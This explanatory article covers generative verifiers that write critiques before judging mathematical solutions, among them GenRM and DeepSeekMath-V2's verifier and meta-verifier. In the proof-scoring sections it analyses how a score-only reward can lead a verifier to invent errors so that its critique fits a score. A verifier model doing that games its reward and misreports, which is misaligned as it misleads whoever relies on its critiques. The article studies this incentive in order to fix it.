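# Generative verifiers that reason before judging a mathematical solution

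## What a generative verifier is and why mathematics needs one

A generative verifier is a language model that reads a mathematical solution, writes a critique of it, and then judges whether the solution is correct. The model that writes the solutions is called the generator, and a single model can do both jobs in separate passes. Researchers use a verifier's verdicts to choose among several attempts at a problem, to send a faulty attempt back for repair, and to reward a generator during training. Verifiers became important in mathematics because of a difficulty with rewards.

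### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. When a problem has a short answer, the reward is easy to compute. A program compares the last line of the solution with an answer key and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, without checking the reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek about a model that writes and checks proofs, credits this method with taking language models from poor scores to the ceiling of AIME and HMMT, two American school competitions with short answers, in about a year. The paper also argues that the method has two fundamental limits.

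One is that a correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning. Suppose the problem asks for the sum of the interior angles of a convex hexagon, and a model writes this (invented) solution:

> Diagonals from one corner cut the hexagon into six triangles. The angles of a triangle add up to 120°. Six times 120° is 720°, so the answer is 720°.

A model asked for the sum of a hexagon's interior angles might say that diagonals from one corner cut it into six triangles, that the angles of each triangle add up to 120°, and that the total is therefore 720°. The answer is correct, so a program that checks only the final answer gives it the full reward. Both steps are false, since the diagonals make four triangles and the angles of each add up to 180°, but the errors cancel because 4 × 180 is also 720. The same method gives 600° for a pentagon, where the true sum is 540°. A sound solution would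 get the same reward as this one, so training makes both more likely. Real cases are usually less crude. A model may work out a few small cases, spot a pattern and assert it without proof, and still reach the correct answer.

The other limit is that many problems have no final answer to compare. One example is proving that the angles of every convex polygon with *n* sides add up to (*n* − 2) × 180°. The formula is already in the question, so a nonsensical proof can end with the same line as a good one. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and are also poor judges of proofs, frequently accepting ones with obvious logical flaws.

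Human experts can mark proofs, but too slowly for reinforcement learning, which needs marks for a vast number of attempts. When OpenAI tested an unreleased model on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, three former winners graded its proofs by hand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. On a podcast shortly before, the mathematician Terence Tao had said of long proofs: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." Research mathematics is even harder to mark, because few people are competent to judge each proof. OpenAI warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), a set of attempts at ten research-level problems, that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

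### Verifiers that score and verifiers that write

The older way to automate marking is with a discriminative verifier, a language model trained as a classifier on solutions labelled "correct" or "incorrect". It reads a problem and a solution and outputs a single number, the estimated probability that the solution is correct, without giving reasons.

A generative verifier gives its judgement as text. In the simplest form that text is a single "Yes" or "No", but the more useful kind first writes a critique that goes through the solution step by step. This written intermediate reasoning is called chain of thought. The critique can inform the verdict as well as explain it, because a language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. A model that has just written out the correct value of some step can therefore use that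 value when it reaches the verdict. A discriminative verifier, which is a classifier, has to score the solution without writing out any steps. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the GenRM method of training generative verifiers, includes an example in which a discriminative verifier gave 0.999 to a solution that had overlooked the word "each" in a question about subscription prices. The generative verifier's critiques caught the error, and its averaged score was 0.0015. The example shows how writing out a step can expose an error that a score alone hides, but it was hand-picked and is not evidence about average performance.

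Another option is to prompt a general-purpose model to judge solutions without training it as a verifier, an approach called LLM-as-a-judge. Zhang and colleagues found it typically weaker than trained verifiers on reasoning tasks.

### How a verdict gets used

Pass@1 is the share of problems that a generator solves with a single sampled solution. Best-of-N uses more compute per problem. The generator samples N solutions, the verifier scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. If a generator gets a problem right in one attempt out of five, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right is $1 - 0.8^8$, or about 83%. Best-of-8 would therefore succeed about 83% of the time with a perfect verifier, but only 20% of the time if the answer were picked at random, the same as with a single attempt. A useful verifier falls between those figures, and one that scores plausible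 but wrong solutions above correct ones can do worse than random picking.

In reinforcement learning, the verifier's score replaces the answer key. Shao and colleagues use a common algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The generator writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and GRPO compares each solution's reward with the group's average. It then adjusts the generator to make solutions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

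Wrong verdicts do more damage in training than in best-of-N, where each one spoils at most one answer. If the verifier accepts one flawed proof in a group and rejects the rest, GRPO makes the generator more likely to write similar proofs, and this effect is reinforced each time the verifier accepts the same flaw.

### False acceptances and false rejections

A verifier can go wrong by accepting a flawed solution (a false acceptance, which many papers call a false positive) or by rejecting a correct one (a false rejection, or false negative). Two rates describe how well it avoids these errors. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, and the true negative rate, TNR, is the share of flawed solutions that it rejects. Here are invented counts for a verifier that has judged 200 solutions:

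| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 108 | 12 (false rejections) | 120 |
| Flawed solutions | 20 (false acceptances) | 60 | 80 |

The TPR is 108/120, or 90%, and the TNR is 60/80, or 75%. Both figures are necessary because a verifier that accepts every solution is useless but still has a TPR of 100%.

A user most wants to know how far to trust an acceptance, and neither rate measures this. In the table, the verifier accepted 128 solutions, of which 20, or about 16%, were flawed. Suppose a verifier with the same two rates is given 200 solutions to much harder problems, and only 20 are correct. It accepts 18 of the correct solutions and a quarter of the 180 flawed ones, or 45, so 71% of the 63 accepted solutions are wrong. This share is higher only because the generator produced more flawed solutions. For open problems, where most attempts fail, even a modest-looking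 rate of false acceptance can mean that flawed solutions far outnumber correct ones among those accepted.

### The generation-verification gap

All of this assumes that the model is better at judging solutions than at producing them. This margin is called the generation-verification gap, and for some tasks it is enormous. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a fair amount of trial and error, while checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication.

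A little algebra shows what happens when the gap closes. Let *p* be the probability that the generator's solution is correct, *t* the verifier's TPR, and *f* the share of the generator's flawed solutions that the verifier accepts, which is 1 minus the TNR. The probability that an accepted solution is correct is then

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

With *p* = 0.2 and the rates from the table (*t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.25), this is 47%, so filtering more than doubles the share of correct solutions. If *f* equals *t*, the expression reduces to *p*, and the verdicts carry no information. The relevant *f* is the rate on this particular generator's mistakes, because a verifier may catch nine out of ten errors that a researcher planted in textbook proofs and still miss most of the errors its own generator makes.

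Shao and colleagues state that natural-language theorem proving lacks the gap between generating and verifying, and that this holds back further improvement. They attribute this partly to training, because rewards for final answers never taught the models to judge a proof. Written proofs are also hard to check because they leave things out. When a proof claims that a bound "clearly" holds, the reader can confirm the claim only by finding the missing argument, which means doing part of the proof. Some errors are omissions, such as a forgotten case, in proofs where no line is false. And if a model wrote down a false lemma because it looked true, the lemma will probably look true when the same model reads it back.

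Developers may still be able to create the gap. DeepSeek's evidence concerns models that had learned from final answers, and the company is itself trying to train better judges. Shao and colleagues start by observing that people can find faults in a proof without having a correct one to compare it with, and that a proof becomes more credible each time a determined attempt to fault it fails. On that view, a developer can create some of the gap by paying for many readings of each proof.

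### What a formal checker settles

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check. Its checker is an ordinary program with fixed rules that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones. Barring bugs and illegitimate extra assumptions, it never accepts an invalid proof of the statement it is given, no matter how long the proof is or how hard it was to find.

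Before Lean can check a proof, a person or a model has to translate the prose and every definition it relies on into code, and the certificate then covers the code rather than the prose. OpenAI's proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions, is an example. The company said that its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and that formalisation and verification took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI allows that its models may have found two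 distinct proofs. Even so, mathematicians who studied the paper were reading an argument that Lean had not checked. Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means what the paper claims, because Lean cannot.

The volume of machine-written mathematics has made verification pressing. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company says each result took, on average, the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and it promises Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to come. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation that posed about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI cautioned that some of the results without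 a formalization could contain errors. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, by the repository's own count in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and that the company revised 14 others. The withdrawn papers belonged to a cluster without Lean proofs, the blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The same post argues that the model must be fairly good at checking its own work, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and had found few. This is only weak evidence so soon after the release, because a specialist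 can need weeks to read a single hard proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is worried about the proofs without Lean verification, which make up more than half of the total. Those can only be checked by a person or a model reading the prose and looking for mistakes.

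## Training a verifier to reason before its verdict

Training a model to find mistakes in prose requires many examples of good critiques, which people write slowly. GenRM, published in August 2024 by Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, uses a language model to write them instead. Supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability the verifier gives to the text of those examples. The verifiers were small open models from Google's Gemma family, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their scores are long out of date, but the supervised method for training verifiers to write critiques comes from this work.

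### From a number to a "Yes"

A discriminative verifier gets its score from a single raw output value of the language model, which a function called the sigmoid squeezes into a number *r* between 0 and 1. Training lowers this loss:

$$-\log r \ \text{ for a correct solution}, \qquad -\log(1-r)\ \text{ for a flawed one.}$$

A score of 0.9 costs about 0.11 if the solution is correct and 2.30 if it is flawed, so confident mistakes cost the most.

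The simplest version of GenRM puts the question in words. The model reads the problem *x*, the solution *y* and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the target is a single token, "Yes" or "No". The loss is the ordinary one for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the target:

$$-\log p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y)\ \text{ for a correct solution}, \qquad -\log p(\text{No}\mid x,y)\ \text{ for a flawed one.}$$

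The verifier's score for a solution is the probability it assigns to "Yes". This is more useful than the word alone because it ranks a "Yes" at 0.6 below a "Yes" at 0.95.

The two losses are almost the same. Once the model puts nearly all its probability on "Yes" and "No", the probability of "No" is about 1 minus the probability of "Yes", and the second formula reduces to the first. This change alone should therefore bring little gain, and Zhang and colleagues found that the one-word version did about as well as a discriminative verifier or slightly better. But the new format leaves room for text before the answer.

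### Putting the critique first

In the full version, the instruction is "Let's verify step by step." and the target is a critique, followed by the question and "Yes" or "No". The loss is a sum over every token in the target, so if a critique is 200 tokens long, the verdict is one term among more than 200. Most of the training therefore goes into imitating the critique, which is why bad critiques do a lot of harm.

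When the trained verifier meets a new solution, it writes its own critique *v*, and the score is the probability of "Yes" after that critique. Sampling involves chance, so a second critique of the same solution can follow a different path and end in a different score. GenRM samples *K* critiques and averages:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes}\mid x, y, v_i).$$

Suppose that the verifier writes four critiques of a flawed solution, and that the probabilities of "Yes" after them are 0.04, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.08. The third critique missed the error, but the average is 0.28, which is low enough for most correct solutions to rank higher. With only one of these critiques, chosen at random, the solution would have a one-in-four chance of scoring 0.90. Zhang and colleagues call this averaging majority voting, although an actual vote would record only three against one and discard the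 probabilities. They used 32 critiques per solution by default. Averaging helps only with mistakes that vary from one critique to the next. If all four critiques had missed the error, the score would have stayed near 0.90.

GenRM catches the error in the streaming-subscription problem, where the discriminative verifier gave a flawed solution 0.999. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but come with a 20% discount as a bundle. The solution calculates the bundle price as 80% of $10, or $8, which gives a total of $18 and a saving of $42. GenRM's critique marks the first two steps correct, then recalculates the bundle price as 80% of the $20 for both services, or $16. This gives a total of $26 and a saving of $34, and the critique ends with the verdict "No".

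GenRM's score of 0.0015 is an average over many critiques. If there were 32, as the default implies, their probabilities of "Yes" add up to about 0.05, so none can have come close to accepting the solution.

In slides for a 2025 conference talk, Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that the discriminative verifier fails on such problems because "LLMs need tokens to think, even for verification".

### Where the training critiques came from

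Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two word tasks simple enough for a program to write the training critiques without errors. One task was to join the last letters of a list of words, and the other was to put words in alphabetical order. Given the answer "apple, courage, cell" for the second task, the program checks each neighbouring pair, finds that "courage" and "cell" are in the wrong order, and ends the critique with "No".

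No program can do this for math word problems. An alternative is to sample critiques from a language model and keep the ones whose verdict matches the answer key. This filter is weak because there are only two possible verdicts, so a model that guesses at random still passes half the time. Suppose a model reasons correctly about 30 solutions out of 100 and guesses on the other 70. It passes the filter on the 30 and on about 35 of the guesses, so more than half of the 65 remaining critiques come from guessing. Drawing more samples makes this worse. With four guesses at the same solution, the chance that at least one passes is about 94%. Filtering a generator's solutions by their final answer is much safer, because a guessed number is rarely correct.

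Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the critic a reference solution, which was another model-written solution that had reached the right final answer. The critic was Gemini 1.0 Pro, the same model that had written the solutions. They prompted it to grade a solution step by step as a mathematics teacher would, to use the reference to find any wrong step, and to end with "Yes" or "No". They then filtered the critiques by verdict. They left the reference out of the fine-tuning examples because the verifier will not have one when it judges new problems.

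The reference solution also makes the filter easier to pass, since a model given the right answer can compare it with the solution's final answer and write "No" without finding the error. So the benefit has to come from the critiques. With the correct intermediate values, Gemini could locate where a solution went wrong, and its critiques were more likely to describe the real mistake.

The trained verifiers write "Expected Answer" next to the steps they check because the prompt had used that label for the reference. They no longer receive a reference, so they work out the expected value themselves. Much of this verification is therefore solving the problem again alongside the solution, which probably limits it to problems the verifier can more or less solve.

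GenRM also has the same weakness as final-answer rewards, because it counts a solution as correct if its final answer matches the key. The hexagon solution's answer matches, so the filter would throw out a careful critique that ended in "No". Zhang and colleagues knew that such labels can be wrong and that an answer checker can fail to recognise a right answer. They therefore kept critiques only for solutions on which more than half of the critiques agreed with the checker. This removes many doubtful cases, but the training data still contain no critique that rightly rejects a solution with a correct final answer.

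Two experiments that each changed one part of the method support the effort spent on critiques. Showing Gemini a reference solution significantly improved the resulting verifier. Training on several critiques per solution instead of one improved both verdict accuracy and best-of-N results. Zhang and colleagues suspect this helps because individual critiques contain errors, and a model trained on several critiques of the same solution is less likely to copy the errors of any one.

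Other evidence suggests that the quality of the critiques can matter a lot. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) studied reward models, which score responses, usually as a stand-in for human preferences. It added critiques from various language models to the training data and tested whether the reward model could pick the better of two responses. On the reasoning questions of the RewardBench benchmark, a reward model built on LLaMA-7B was right 54.5% of the time without critiques. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised this to 75.0%, while critiques from the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered it to 43.1%, which is below chance. A 35-billion-parameter model did slightly better with those weak critiques than with none (73.9% against 71.8%), so a stronger model may be able to ignore bad critiques.

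### Learning to solve and to judge together

Because GenRM's verdict is ordinary text, one model can learn to verify and to solve problems with the same kind of loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{verify}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{solve}}.$$

The first term covers critiques and verdicts for both correct and flawed solutions. The second term, weighted by λ, covers only correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 1/4 for the mathematics problems and 1/3 for the word tasks.

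Adding correct solutions to the training data improved verification on every task, with or without critiques, although adding too many made it worse again. Adding critiques to a generator's training data also improved its solutions, as measured by best-of-N with a perfect verifier. A gain on this measure means that the generator more often finds at least one correct solution in N attempts, not necessarily that a single attempt is better. The gain was larger on the word tasks than on grade-school mathematics, perhaps because the program's critiques for the word tasks were perfect and Gemini's for mathematics were not.

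### How much the critiques helped

The main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with about 1,300 test questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of them with a single attempt, and 93.4% when the 9-billion-parameter GenRM verifier chose among 16 attempts. Zhang and colleagues note that this was higher than the scores of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested verifiers trained only on grade-school problems on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. The share solved rose from 28% with one attempt to 44.6% when the verifier chose among 32. On the two word tasks, the average rose from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would have achieved.

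These figures compare one attempt with many, so they include the benefit of having any decent verifier. Comparing GenRM with a discriminative verifier that chooses from the same solutions is a better measure of what the critiques add. On GSM8K the difference was small. GenRM needed about 13 solutions to match the discriminative verifier's best-of-16 result, or 1.2 times fewer. On MATH it needed 5 solutions instead of 32, or 6.4 times fewer. But needing fewer solutions doesn't necessarily save compute, because at 32 critiques per solution, GenRM generates 160 critiques to judge those 5 solutions, while the discriminative verifier scores each of its 32 solutions in one short pass.

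Zhang and colleagues also tried the grade-school verifiers on the mathematics parts of MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions.

| MMLU subject | One attempt | Discriminative verifier | GenRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

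GenRM's lead grows with the difficulty of the subject, from half a point to 3.5 points. This is consistent with its larger advantage on MATH and suggests that writing out the reasoning matters more when the problems are unlike the training data. Still, either verifier provides most of the improvement over a single attempt in this table.

It is hard to say how much of GenRM's lead comes from writing a critique when it judges a solution, and how much from better training data. The discriminative verifier learned from labels alone, while GenRM learned from thousands of critiques written by Gemini 1.0 Pro. Zhang and colleagues stress, correctly, that the method needs no model stronger than the generator, but in these experiments Gemini 1.0 Pro was more capable than any of the Gemma verifiers. Still, the verifiers did more than copy their teacher, since Gemini 1.0 Pro did worse than the small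 models trained on its critiques when it was prompted to judge solutions without a reference and given the same 32 votes. It had written those critiques with a correct solution in view, so they were better than anything it could reliably write unaided.

The advantage over discriminative verifiers held for all three sizes of Gemma model tested on MATH. Averaging just two critiques gave better results than using a single critique generated by always choosing the most likely next token.

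### Right verdicts from wrong critiques

Some of the critiques that Zhang and colleagues print reach the right verdict despite faulty reasoning. One problem asks what percentage of Carol's time went into editing a song if she spent 4 hours writing it, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The solution correctly adds the times to 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and answers 12%. The correct answer is 20%. GenRM's critique identifies this mistake, but it also marks the correct total as wrong and "corrects" it to the same 7.5 hours. The average score over 32 critiques was 0.2498, about what would result if 8 had fully accepted the solution and 24 had fully rejected it, so the verdict was much less certain than in the streaming example.

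In another problem, John is 28 and was twice as old as Jim when Digimon came out 20 years ago. The solution uses *x* for Jim's age at the time and 2*x* for John's. John was 8 then, so the equation should be 2*x* = 8, but the solution has 2*x* − 20 = 28 and concludes that Jim is now 44. The critique marks this equation as correct and the last step as wrong, although the last step's only error is the number carried over from an earlier step. The critique then solves the problem again, gets the correct age of 24, and rejects the solution because the answers differ.

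A flawed critique with a correct verdict hardly matters when choosing among 16 solutions, because best-of-N uses only the score. It matters much more if a generator will revise its solution, since it would be told to repair a correct step. It also matters for proofs, which have no final answer, so a verifier can't make up for a bad critique by solving the problem again and comparing answers. Filtering by verdict would have kept both of these critiques as training examples.

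### A critique followed by a score

At almost the same time, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) used a similar idea in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* to train reward models for general preferences, covering chat and safety as well as reasoning. Their model writes a critique of a response, and then a separate output layer, called a reward head, computes a score from the prompt, the response and the critique. The model is trained on pairs of responses to score the preferred one higher. On RewardBench, the critiques raised average accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 for a 70-billion-parameter one. The gains in best-of-16 were smaller, at 1.84 and 0.89 points. Zhang and colleagues object that the separate head rules out GenRM's joint training on solving and verifying, and that the critiques were not filtered for correctness.

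Ankner and colleagues' most useful finding for GenRM is that verdicts are more accurate when they are trained on the model's own critiques. They first fine-tuned each of their two models on critiques by Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model, then had it write its own critiques and trained its reward head on those. When they trained the head on Llama-3.1-405B's critiques instead, average accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the smaller model and 3.03 for the larger. The likely reason is that those critiques differed in quality from the ones the head receives in use. GenRM has the same mismatch, because it is trained to output "Yes" or "No" after Gemini's critiques but does so after its own in use, so it may lose some accuracy in the same way.

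Averaging also helped much less than in GenRM. Scores averaged over up to 16 critiques improved accuracy only on reasoning questions, by at most 0.70 points. On those questions, the benefit was consistent only for responses of one or two sentences. For longer responses, accuracy fell after eight critiques. These were small models judging general reasoning, but the result suggests that a method that works on a five-line word problem may not work on a long proof.

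### What later systems kept

Writing the critique before the verdict is the practice that has lasted best. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, groups GenRM with other models that write critiques, including DeepSeek-GRM, a general-purpose model that also writes out the principles behind its scores. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares seven versions of a preference model, all of which write a critique before choosing between two responses. DeepSeekMath-V2 also writes a critique before giving a score when it judges proofs.

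Later work has also kept the verdict's probability as a score, sometimes without the critiques. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a generative verifier's confidence as the reward for reinforcement learning in subjects beyond mathematics. That verifier has a reference answer to compare with and does without the step-by-step critiques that GenRM was trained on. This is reasonable for checking whether two answers agree, but it doesn't help with a proof that has no reference.

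Later work has most often replaced or added to the step of imitating a fixed set of critiques. Zhang and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning as a next step, and the models compared in *EnGRICH* include some trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and one trained by imitation alone. *ConsistRM* (2026) describes a verifier that trains itself without human feedback, partly through a reward for critiques that agree in meaning. The method improved the benchmark results of two further models by 1.3 and 1.6 points. Rewarding agreement is risky, though, because it can also reward critiques that all make the same mistake.

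Researchers have also begun to score critiques separately from verdicts. *EnGRICH* used GPT-5.5 to turn human feedback on each pair of responses into a checklist and match the claims in a model's critique against it. The score is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of claims and checklist points. A critique with five claims, three of which match a checklist of four points, gets 6/9, or about 0.67, whether or not the model chose the right response. This test is for preferences and depends on people having written down their reasons, but a critique like the one of Carol's timesheet would lose marks for its made-up error.

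## Scoring proofs and checking the critiques

Proofs have no answer key, so Shao and colleagues had mathematical experts score proofs written by a DeepSeek model. They then used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier to give the same scores. During this training, the verifier writes its own critiques and has no example critiques to learn from.

### Learning to give an expert's score

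The problems came from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 of them, giving priority to olympiads, team selection tests and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. A variant of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking, a general reasoning model, wrote the proofs. Left to itself it tended to write short proofs with many errors, so they prompted it to revise its work over several rounds. The experts then scored a random sample of proofs from different areas of mathematics, using three scores:

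- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof that justifies every step
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof that has a fatal error or a severe gap, or that doesn't address the problem

To score 1, a proof that uses a result from a paper must also prove that result. This is stricter than ordinary mathematical practice, but it stops a model from relying on a convenient theorem that may not exist.

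The verifier started as a model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on reasoning in mathematics and code. In training, it reads a problem and a proof, writes a critique and ends with a score *s′*. If the expert's score was *s*, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \left(1 - |s' - s|\right).$$

The format term is 1 if the response contains a set opening phrase and gives a score in the required place, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof worth 1 receives a reward of 0.5, and one that gives it 0 receives a reward of 0.

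If a verifier gets partial credit for a near miss, the middle score can be its best choice when it is unsure. Suppose that a proof has a 40% chance of being worth 0, a 40% chance of being worth 1 and a 20% chance of being worth 0.5. Scoring it either 0 or 1 gives an average reward of 0.5, while scoring it 0.5 gives 0.6. The verifier may therefore choose 0.5 without having a minor error in mind, and then has to come up with a flaw for the critique to justify that score.

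### Right scores for invented errors

This reward does not depend on the critique's content, apart from a fixed phrase. When a proof is flawed, a verifier that gives the right score earns the full reward even if the errors it names do not exist. This is less of a problem for sound proofs, because the right score is 1 and a critique that invents an error will usually end in a lower score. GenRM's verdict filter had a similar weakness, but reinforcement learning rewards such critiques repeatedly throughout training.

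Here is an invented proof that *a*/*b* + *b*/*a* ≥ 2 for all positive numbers *a* and *b*:

> Since (*a* − *b*)² ≥ 0, we have *a*² + *b*² ≥ 2*ab*. Dividing by *ab* gives *a*/*b* + *b*/*a* ≥ 2.

Suppose a strict expert gives the proof 0.5 because it never mentions that *ab* is positive, and dividing by a negative number would reverse the inequality. A critique that points out this omission and gives 0.5 earns a reward of 1. A critique that gives 0.5 because it falsely claims that *a*² + *b*² ≥ 2*ab* fails when *a* = *b* also earns 1, even though both sides then equal 2*a*².

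DeepSeek wanted its generator to repair proofs in response to critiques, and this one would lead it to rewrite a correct step.

How often verifiers invent errors depends heavily on the model. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had models check olympiad proofs several times each and reject a proof if any check reported an error. They reviewed by hand some rejected proofs that human graders had given full marks. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. For GPT-5, 2 of 20 were nonsense, 9 were about minor errors, and 9 were about critical errors that the graders had missed.

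These counts leave out the case in which DeepSeek's reward fails, where a verifier rejects a flawed proof because of an invented error. Such a rejection counts as correct, so Huang and colleagues did not review it. The rate of invented errors on flawed proofs could be higher or lower.

### Grading the critiques

DeepSeek's solution is a meta-verifier, a model that reads a problem, a proof and a critique, and judges whether the errors named in the critique are real and justify the score the critique gives. To train it, Shao and colleagues had experts grade critiques written by the initial verifier, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained the meta-verifier to match these grades, using the same kind of reward for format and score. Like the verifier, the meta-verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a score, in this case by summarizing the faults in the critique.

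The rating depends mainly on whether the errors that the critique names are valid. The critique gets 0 if none are valid and 0.5 if only some are. If all are valid, it gets 1, unless it words something inaccurately or the score it gives the proof does not fit the errors it found, in which case it gets 0.5. The meta-verifier must also check that the proof contains the steps that the critique attributes to it.

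Shao and colleagues then continued training the verifier with this rating as a third term in the reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times \left(1 - |s' - s|\right) \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

The table shows the old and new rewards for critiques of the inequality proof, which is worth 0.5. These values hold if every critique has the right format and the meta-verifier follows its rubric correctly.

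| Critique | Score given | Old reward | Meta-verifier's rating | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the real omission | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names only an invented error | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names the real omission but scores it too harshly | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Names the real omission and an invented error | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finds no errors | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The critique with the invented error now receives no reward. The critique that identifies the real omission but gives the wrong score loses reward twice for that score, which is too far from the expert's and does not fit the error. It therefore receives less than a critique that misses the omission.

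The new reward also makes the verifier more cautious about reporting minor errors. Suppose it suspects one minor error, which is real with probability *q*. The proof is worth 0.5 if the error is real and 1 if it isn't. Naming the error and giving 0.5 earns *q* on average, because a false objection earns nothing. Naming no error and giving 1 earns 0.5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 − 0.5*q*. Naming the error is therefore better only if *q* is above two-thirds. Under the old reward, the threshold was one-half, because a false objection with a score of 0.5 still earned 0.5. For a suspected fatal error, which would make the proof worth 0, the threshold is one-half under both rewards.

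A critique also gets no credit for being complete. If a proof has three serious errors, naming one of them can get the same rating as naming all three, and each further objection risks lowering the rating. This is fine for scoring a proof, but a generator that has to repair the proof would benefit from the full list.

On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier gave these ratings and had also supplied the reward used to train the verifier. The gain shows that the training carried over to new proofs, but part of it could come from critiques that the meta-verifier rates higher even though they are no better. A blind expert comparison of critiques from before and after training would be better evidence, but Shao and colleagues do not report one.

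The averages are also hard to interpret because a critique that names no errors normally gets a 1. For example, suppose 40% of the critiques named no errors and got full marks. The average for the others would then have risen from 0.75 to about 0.93. Accuracy did not change, so if the ratings are right, the earlier verifier could sometimes detect that a proof was flawed without locating the error, and the extra training helped it identify a real error without making it better at recognising flawed proofs.

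Shao and colleagues trained the improved verifier on both sets of expert scores, so that a single model can judge proofs and grade critiques. They did not compare generators trained with and without meta-verification, so readers cannot tell from the paper how much meta-verification improved the proofs.

### Is it easier to check an error than to find one?

Meta-verification is worth doing only if a model can check a reported error more reliably than it can find one. Shao and colleagues state that checking is easier and that language models need fewer examples to learn it, but they give no figures for either claim.

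Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model, two tasks based on 94 solutions to research-level problems, 59 of them flawed. In the first task, the model judged each whole solution 15 times, and the share of rejections was the score. In the second, it received the solution with one proposed error and judged 15 times whether that error was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.

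They measured both with AUROC, which for whole solutions is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed solution gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen valid one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model reached 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors.

The difference is large, but the two figures use different labels. People judged the whole solutions, while GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, decided which proposed errors were serious. The 0.90 therefore measures agreement with another model. It could also be high partly because many of the proposed errors are easy to dismiss.

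Another experiment avoids the problem with labels. Nie and colleagues built OSVerify, a verifier in which one pass proposes errors and another checks each of them 16 times. They compared it with 16 ordinary verdicts on the whole solution, setting each method's threshold so that it rejected at most 5% of valid solutions. On the research problems, which had human labels, OSVerify rejected 58.0% of the flawed solutions and the ordinary verdicts rejected 35.9%. On problems from the Putnam, an American university competition, OSVerify rejected 70.4% and the ordinary verdicts 38.4%.

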